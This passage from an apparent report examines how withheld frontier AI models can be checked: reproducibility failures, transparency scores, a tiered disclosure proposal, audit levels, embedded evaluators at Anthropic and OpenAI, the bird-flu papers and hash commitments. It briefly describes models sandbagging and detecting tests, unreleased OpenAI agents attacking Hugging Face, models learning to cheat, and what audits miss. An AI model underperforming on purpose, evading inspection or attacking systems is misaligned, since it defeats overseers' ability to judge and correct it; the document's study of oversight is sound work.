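Even an unrestricted commercial model is available only as long as the company chooses to offer it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. OpenAI's models were used in 69 of them, and 18 of those 69 came with materials that looked complete. Only five of the 18 studies would run. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost approached $500. They partly reproduced two and could not fully reproduce any.

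One of the studies that failed to reproduce had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 new runs, the best result was 56%. The original paper did not say which version of GPT-4 it used, so the gap could come from a change in the model or from something else in the set-up. Another study had relied mostly on a model that OpenAI had since retired. When Angermeir and colleagues tried its method on a model that was still available, in two of three programming languages it did worse than the simpler method it was meant to improve on.

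Randomness also made results harder to reproduce. In one of the two partly successful cases, the share of reported software flaws that were real ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs of the same test. A paper that reports only one such run could mislead readers even if nobody did anything wrong.

Retired models were a problem in about five of the 18 studies, but missing files and software conflicts were more common. Among all 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 with too little to be usable. Companies that withdraw models are therefore responsible for only part of the failure, and researchers could fix much of the rest. Conference badges did not help much, since half of the papers certified for reusable materials no longer met the requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that such badges do not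 guarantee working code, though it reported modest progress in recent years.

When a repeated study gives a different result, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a change in the model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated part of an earlier study with GPT-4o and found scores that were on average 6.5 percentage points lower on the same 195 coding tasks, but it also changed several other parts of the study. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 made it impossible to match the original numbers exactly, even with the same method.

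Many biomedical studies may soon be hard to reproduce because the models they used are being retired. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of named models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In about 42% of these uses, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo together account for 3,746 of the uses, and OpenAI had scheduled both for retirement on 23 October 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues measured how many studies are at risk, but did not try to repeat any of them.

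A model can also disappear while researchers are still working on it. For *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), researchers had to finish their runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic withdrew it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight models in its main comparison went offline a month after testing. The authors then withdrew one of their findings, that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible by design. Their evidence could not show whether the models or the test software had been at fault, and the models were no longer available.

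They also wrote that nobody could now re-examine one of the four models, a version of Google's Gemma 3. That is probably an overstatement, because Google published Gemma 3's weights and anyone with a copy can still run it.

The most encouraging result comes from a team that repeated a study while the model was still available. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) revisits an earlier test of how well GPT-4 finds flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain. The original study found that GPT-4 caught most of the flaws but also raised many false alarms. The new team ran the same prompts on the same 142 contracts five times and got the same pattern.

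They then gave the same test to other models. Gemma 3 behaved much like GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 did the opposite, raising fewer false alarms and missing many more flaws. If OpenAI had already shut GPT-4 down, a team with only DeepSeek's model might have concluded that the original study was wrong, when its findings were correct for GPT-4 but did not apply to every model.

How much withholding a model harms reproducibility depends on what a study claims. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice between open and closed models as a decision about method and justify it by the kind of conclusion they want to draw. That advice cannot help researchers studying one particular closed model. In those cases, the developer would have to preserve the exact version it tested, which it can do without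 ever letting the public use the model.

### What developers report about their tests

Outsiders who cannot rerun a test can still ask how the developer ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover, for example, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

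STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not the quality of the test, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that others may be unable to reproduce the results even from a very detailed report, because the model or the questions may be private.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 and found that small details can matter a great deal. OpenAI had tested its o3 model on a set of virology problems and reported a score of 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the non-profit research organisation that wrote the test, later ran a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and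 o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no progress in an ability that had improved.

The other two reports, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had gaps. Google DeepMind compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

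None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described how the testers had prompted the model, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. All three came out before the STREAM standard existed, and the graders had helped to write it. However, the graders had also picked three of the most detailed reports then available. Most of the gaps would be easy to close. For example, printing one sample question with the dangerous parts removed would reveal very little.

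The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies each year on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 for 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is less clear than it looks, because 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. Several questions also became stricter, and some of the companies had not been scored before. The answers about reproducibility, however, do not depend on comparison with earlier years. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk, and no company did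 so for tests of its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about what a developer of the most powerful models could safely publish, because IBM has much less to protect. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it releases the model's weights.

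### Matching a safety claim to its evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has its standards backwards, which it calls an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, it says, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important. Claims that a powerful model is safe can decide whether a company releases it, yet readers often get only a summary.

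Wan and colleagues' counts fit this description: two companies made tests of ability repeatable, one did so for tests of risk, and none did so for tests of safeguards. But the contrast with ordinary research probably overstates how reproducible that research is, and safety claims may be the worst case of a general problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of standard machine learning work as high, giving image recognition as their example, whereas Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce a single study.

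The proposal would have NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, set rules for the papers it accepts. The rules would apply when a paper uses its results to argue that a very large model, or a smaller one with dangerous abilities, is safe enough, has adequate safeguards, or falls above or below a danger threshold. For each such claim, authors would state the model version tested, the setting, the surrounding software, and the remaining uncertainty. They would also place each claim in one of three tiers, and the tier would limit how strongly they could state it.

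Suppose a developer writes a paper arguing that its new model's safeguards are strong enough for general release. The developer asked the model for help with hacking 600 times, and the model gave useful help 12 times, or 2%. In the scope statement, the developer reports that it tested the launch version with all safeguards on, offline, using single requests and no outside tools, and that a second AI model graded the answers. The developer also gives a margin of error. By a standard calculation, 12 cases in 600 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 3.5% for requests of this kind.

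| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What this paper could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the test materials would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, grading rules, the exact model version and instructions for a rerun | The safeguards are strong enough, within the stated scope |
| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Access for confidential reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for anything left out | The same, with the reviewers' caveats attached |
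| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can review it | The developer counted 12 failures in 600 requests, which does not settle whether release is safe |

The 600 requests might themselves be useful to hackers, so the developer would probably ask for the controlled tier. Suppose the reviewers then have human experts grade 300 of the answers, and the experts disagree with the AI grader on 15, or 5%. That is more than the 2% the paper reports. If the grader overlooked useful help in most of those 15, the true failure rate could be several times higher. The reviewers could ask the authors to have people grade all 600 answers, or to weaken the conclusion. Readers would learn about the problem without seeing the requests.

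Nobody outside would have found the faulty grader in the restricted tier, which is a good reason not to let the paper conclude that release is safe. The authors could still mention their figure as background, but NeurIPS would not accept an empirical paper whose main result depended on it.

The same logic applies to a claim that a model is too dangerous to release. A developer that showed its evidence to nobody could not present the danger as established.

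The public tier requires authors to publish enough for others to rerun the test, but if the model is withheld, the prompts, code and version number are of little use because outsiders cannot run it. For an internal-only model, the controlled tier is the best a developer can realistically offer, and it allows reproduction only if reviewers can use the model as well as read the files. Even then, only a handful of people can reproduce the result, and everyone else has to rely on their report.

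Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the system over three years, starting with a checklist, then a trial of confidential review for at most five papers per conference, and then public labels on accepted papers. If authors chose the wrong tier, the conference would first ask them to revise. If they refused, it would downgrade the claim. It would reject a paper outright if the authors had asked for secrecy in bad faith.

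### Objections to the three tiers

The controlled tier largely resolves the possible objection that no one can demand reproducibility because some safety tests are too dangerous to publish. Ethics boards already review private medical records, and security teams already examine unpublished software flaws. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that results from a fixed test may not hold once real users have the model, but they argue that the scope statement would at least stop authors from presenting an offline test as proof of safety in everyday use.

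Confidential reviewers might be too close to the companies they judge, because few people are qualified to review this work and some of them have ties to the developers. The proposal would limit reviewers to three-year terms, log their access to the files, and exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the company in the past two. These rules are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool and may exclude the people who know the model's weaknesses best. How well such reviewers can stand in for the public depends mostly on who they are and what they can see.

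A more serious difficulty is that a developer that dislikes NeurIPS's rules can publish its claims on its own website instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their most significant technical work to the conference because peer review gives it a standing that a company post lacks. They add that readers learn something about a claim if the company cannot show its evidence even to confidential reviewers.

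This is a fair answer for research papers, but it does not work for most of the claims that accompany a release. Anthropic explained its decision about Claude Mythos Preview in a system card and on its website the day it announced the model. A conference review takes months and could not have checked the claims by then. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example. They call its disclosure the most cooperative currently observable, with a long public report and tests by outside bodies, but point out that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

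Readers can ask the same questions about each claim in a system card, even though a conference cannot label the card: which version the developer tested, under what conditions, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence. If nobody has, they can treat the claim like one in the restricted tier, as background that does not settle whether the model is safe.

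## Can chosen inspectors check a model on the public's behalf?

A developer that won't let the public use a model can still let a few outsiders examine it and report what they find. Everyone else then depends on the inspectors as well as the developer. This is an improvement only if the inspectors have enough access to detect a false claim and are free to publish their findings.

### What an inspector can see

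A developer can make structured access shallow or deep. Suppose a developer claims its new model can break into company networks and invites an inspector to check the claim.

With black-box access, the shallowest kind, an inspector enters prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. The inspector can find out how often the model, as the developer has set it up, gives useful help with an attack, but not whether a refusal comes from a safety filter or from the model's inability to help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system and an inspector can easily repeat the questions.

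If the developer also switches off the safeguards, the inspector can measure what someone could do with the model after getting round them. Claims that a model is dangerous are mostly about this worst case. But the model may still underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can detect when someone is testing them, and a sandbagging model may look just like a weak one.

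The next level of access includes the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while answering. The inspector can search the activations for signs of sandbagging, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it has not shown. Neither method is fully reliable yet. Even an inspector who completely understood one model could not tell from it whether the company was running a stronger one it had not mentioned.

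The inspector needs access to the company's documents and staff to answer questions about the company. Release checklists, incident reports and interviews can show whether managers followed their own rules before deploying the model internally, but not anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need not only to question a model but also to have access to its inner workings and information about how the company built and deployed it.

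The timing of an inspection also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, was hoping to work inside AI companies when it published this argument, but its point about Hugging Face is right. The point applies even more to an internal-only model, which may never reach a final test before release.

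### Four levels of assurance

Inspectors who have seen less should report their conclusions with less confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much to rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
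| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, rules that staff ignore | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment |
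| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At level 1, they accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that their samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 4 is meant to be good enough for a treaty between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

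An accurate audit of one model can also give a false impression of the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may sell one well-guarded model while keeping several riskier ones in its laboratories, and an audit of the first would reveal little about the others. Even a correct conclusion about the audited model may soon become misleading if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the conditions behind it change.

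Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that stand to gain influence if companies adopt the proposal. Even so, they openly acknowledge in their table how little the cheaper audits can detect.

A small audit may be enough to check many claims that a model is dangerous. If a developer says its model can attack a network, an inspector can confirm this by watching the model do it. Britain's AISI needed only ten attempts to confirm that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network. A claim that a model is safe to use inside the company is much harder to check, because the inspector has to rule out failures that nobody has seen. Inspectors can therefore help more easily with the claim that a model is too dangerous to release than with the question of whether the developer should be using it.

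In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that the science can't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have no settled way to measure this risk. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or only better at the tests. Cotra values outside evaluators but wants the evidence itself made public, since people can't develop standards from judgments they can't examine.

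Her objection carries less weight for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't, but it is strong for a model's own behavior. An inspector who has seen everything and reports that the risk is low is still giving an opinion, and other experts need the evidence to argue with it. Brundage and colleagues partly concede this point, saying auditors don't yet have accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria.

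### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Two governments were testing models before the events of 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their first joint test, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and that testers trying to bypass its safeguards obtained "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes could therefore publish an unwelcome finding, but the American institute was testing under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

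METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports by the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei went further, committing the company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

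Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But the negotiations over terms were difficult. According to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

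Anthropic announced its first terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic withheld the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share it when the question was important enough.

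OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

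| Inspector | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of staff | Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories; METR may dispute this publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed questions, models and periods | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out; interviews need its confirmation or independent proof |
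| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for non-public material to come out; nothing on internal-only models |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators, and SecureBio's narrow terms are those of the lowest tier. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and, unlike those in the lowest, don't need approval to publish. METR is in the third tier. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after its current review.

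METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. It looks roughly like level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, with a few features of level 3. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. That seems correct for the first phase. OpenAI may still keep the promise, since Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

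### The auditor in the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent inspection again on 29 September, when their executives and those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent "external auditor or evaluator", and assign a committee of independent board members to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not name the auditors or set a standard for what they must test.

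Officials and the companies met again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, so some auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

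It is also unclear who would qualify. OpenAI said in its November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. The original wording, which allows an "evaluator", probably covers them. But the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests lasting work, and a six-week pilot of selected tests would fit that wording only on a generous reading.

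### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Each member of the Transluce team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company can reasonably check people before showing them its secrets, but if it selects its inspectors, it can also decline to invite a critical one back. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

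Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture were already running a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not meet that standard. It may still do careful work, but readers of a favourable report would have good reason to wonder whether the business relationship had influenced it.

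Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. This removes the most obvious pressure, but another remains, because Transluce hopes for deeper access next year and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors in general face similar pressure, because even if a fee doesn't depend on the findings, the next contract might. At level 3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

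Someone has to pay for inspections. In CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" A level 2 audit costs very little for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, but a non-profit that refuses their money has to raise a million dollars or more elsewhere for each audit.

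Gyges argues that METR is not independent even without a fee. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and says Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

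The accountancy comparison is fair, but applying it would exclude many of the people who understand these models, because the field is small. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published METR's terms, which protect the right to publish better than a sceptic might have expected. The terms do not resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and neither side has mentioned a law that would stop it from ending the arrangement.

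### Who can block publication

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an inspector can publish when a developer allows it. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and described the agents' reasoning. METR could have obtained that information only from internal records. Redwood Research, another non-profit, published its own findings at the same time.

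OpenAI's unreleased models had carried out the attack. Three months later, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce barred Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, although Transluce's staff will examine at least one. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public version will cover only models that people can already use. This restriction matters more than all the others to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI is right to keep a model internal, because the inspectors will know something about the answer but can't publish it.

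Redactions are easier to defend, since a report on a model's hacking skills might contain a working attack. But commercial secrets and evidence of risk often overlap. Details of a training method might help a competitor and also explain why a model learned to cheat. Anthropic set narrow categories of removable material in advance. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A reader may therefore get Apollo's conclusion without the evidence for it, which is the situation Cotra warned about.

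All three evaluators can at least tell readers what is missing. METR may say if it thinks Anthropic cut too much. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the arrangement. This right is useful because a conspicuous gap can embarrass a company into filling it, but it doesn't let evaluators reveal the missing information.

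Interviews are a particular difficulty. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can suggest employees to interview but may speak only to those OpenAI selects. Apollo also can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's claim that contradicts the company unless the company confirms it or Apollo finds other proof.

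Employees may be wary of talking to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. CNBC did not establish which account was right. If Balesni is right about the fear, inspectors would learn less from interviewing employees, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

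### What follows a bad finding

Anthropic has defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. If METR finds that a model is out of control, it can publish the finding, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

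The evaluators do part of what Bovens's definition requires of a forum. They can question the company and judge its answers, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, which is a good reason to use inspectors. However, the company has not committed to any particular response to the evaluators' findings.

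In the clearest public example so far, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The criticism was mild, but it showed that METR was willing to criticise the company in public. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR disagreed about the risk itself.

OpenAI's evaluators can take a complaint to its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI has said since 2024 can delay a release. This power doesn't cover a model that is only used internally, because there is no release to delay. The committee is also part of OpenAI's own governance. The Accord uses the same design, in which auditors report to a board committee. Boards can be demanding, but in Bovens's terms they are part of the actor that owes the explanation.

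Government testers do answer to someone else. AISI reports to ministers, who answer to Parliament. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a worrying result could have serious consequences for a developer. This gives CAISI more influence than any non-profit has, but it may also make developers more careful about what they share, as long as sharing is voluntary.

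Brundage and colleagues propose other ways to give audits consequences. An auditor who is refused access without good reason should assume the worst and say so, as financial auditors may. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could bar them from auditing, as the United States arranged for accountants after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Without such a body, the public has no systematic way to tell a thorough inspector from a lenient one. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and legislators could make audits compulsory.

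Inspectors could restore some of the reproducibility that is lost when a company withholds a model. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and they should record their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat the work. But OpenAI has given its four evaluators largely separate questions, so none is due to repeat another's results. Assigning a second team to the same question would cost more but provide the confirmation that scientists normally expect.

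### Fifty organisations, or one country

Customers with restricted access can also examine a model, but they are poor substitutes for inspectors. The organisations that used Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing wanted to secure their own systems, and at first they could not share their findings outside the programme. They also gained a benefit that others lacked. Solaiman and colleagues observe that who gets access, and how, shapes who can benefit from an AI system.

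The unfairness varies with what the chosen organisations do. When one of them finds a flaw in FreeBSD and the maintainers repair it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including people outside Glasswing. When JPMorganChase uses the model to find flaws in its private systems, its customers benefit but a small bank's customers do not. Attackers may turn to the small bank because it is now the easier target. A developer that can admit only fifty organisations therefore has a good argument for starting with those that produce widely used software, and a weaker one for including a large bank ahead of its competitors.

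If the danger is real, a short list is hard to avoid at first, because every new user adds some risk of a leak or misuse. But excluded organisations can reasonably complain if they do not know the criteria or cannot apply, and their complaint grows stronger the longer the restriction lasts. Anthropic reduced the problem when it lengthened its list in June. Solaiman and colleagues point out that free computing credits help researchers with few resources, and an inspector from a poor university needs them as much as a customer does.

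Nationality is a cruder criterion. The June order shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's models, and the government then restored access first to some trusted American organisations. A hospital in Kenya or Portugal may run the same software as one in Ohio and be just as exposed to an attack. The US government can reply that it is responsible for its own citizens and can more easily check and punish American firms. Those reasons justify some preference, but they do little for the billions of people who face the same danger and have no say in who gets the tools to defend against it.

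Such rules could also keep inspectors out. The order, read literally, covered the staff of Britain's AISI, who have done some of the best public testing of these models. Brundage and colleagues warn that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some of what an auditor needs.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, the US government tried to limit dangerous knowledge to people with a good reason to have it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and had submitted papers on the work to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

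In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials would give the missing details to scientists and health workers who needed them.

Nobody found a workable way to share the details with only the people who needed them. Health workers watching for a pandemic needed to know which mutations to look for, and many of them worked in countries where the virus was circulating. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, across many countries, and then keep the details from spreading further. American laws on freedom of information and export control complicated this. Restricting the details also raised a question of fairness, because Fouchier's team had started from a virus collected in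 Indonesia, and countries that supply samples expect to share in what scientists learn from them.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board examined revised versions in March and voted to change its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

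Practical difficulties influenced the board's decision, but so did the revised papers and new information, which had changed some members' view of the risks and benefits. Because there was no system for sharing the details with selected people, the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody, and the second option would have excluded the people who most needed the information.

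A company that keeps its model on its own servers can give an inspector access for six weeks and then close the account, whereas journals could not take back a list of mutations once a scientist had read it. Temporary access solves much of the problem of onward spread, as long as the inspector does not leave with working attacks. Someone still has to decide who qualifies as an inspector, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have mostly decided this for the rest of the world.

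## Can a developer prove a claim without showing the model?

An inspector's report is useful only to people who trust the inspector. Cryptography can reduce the trust required by letting a developer prove a narrow statement about something it keeps secret. A developer can commit in advance to a secret document, prove mathematically that a secret model earned a certain score, or run the model and the test together inside a sealed processor.

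### Committing to a secret report

A hash function is a procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can realistically work back from the hash to the document or find two documents with the same hash. Someone who publishes a hash has therefore committed to a document without revealing it.

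Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an email program on 3 March and writes, "A password longer than 256 characters crashes the server." She adds a random string of 32 letters and digits, hashes the sentence and the string together, and publishes the hash that day. In June, after the maintainers have repaired the flaw, she publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can then hash the two together and compare the result with the hash she published in March. A match shows that the sentence existed by 3 March and has not changed since.

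Without the random string, an attacker might discover the flaw by guessing, because short reports follow a pattern. If there are 1,000 likely programs, 100 common kinds of flaw and 100 places to look in each program, the attacker has ten million sentences to try. An ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute and see which one matches. With the random string, the attacker would also have to guess the string, which has more than 10⁴⁹ possible values.

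### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

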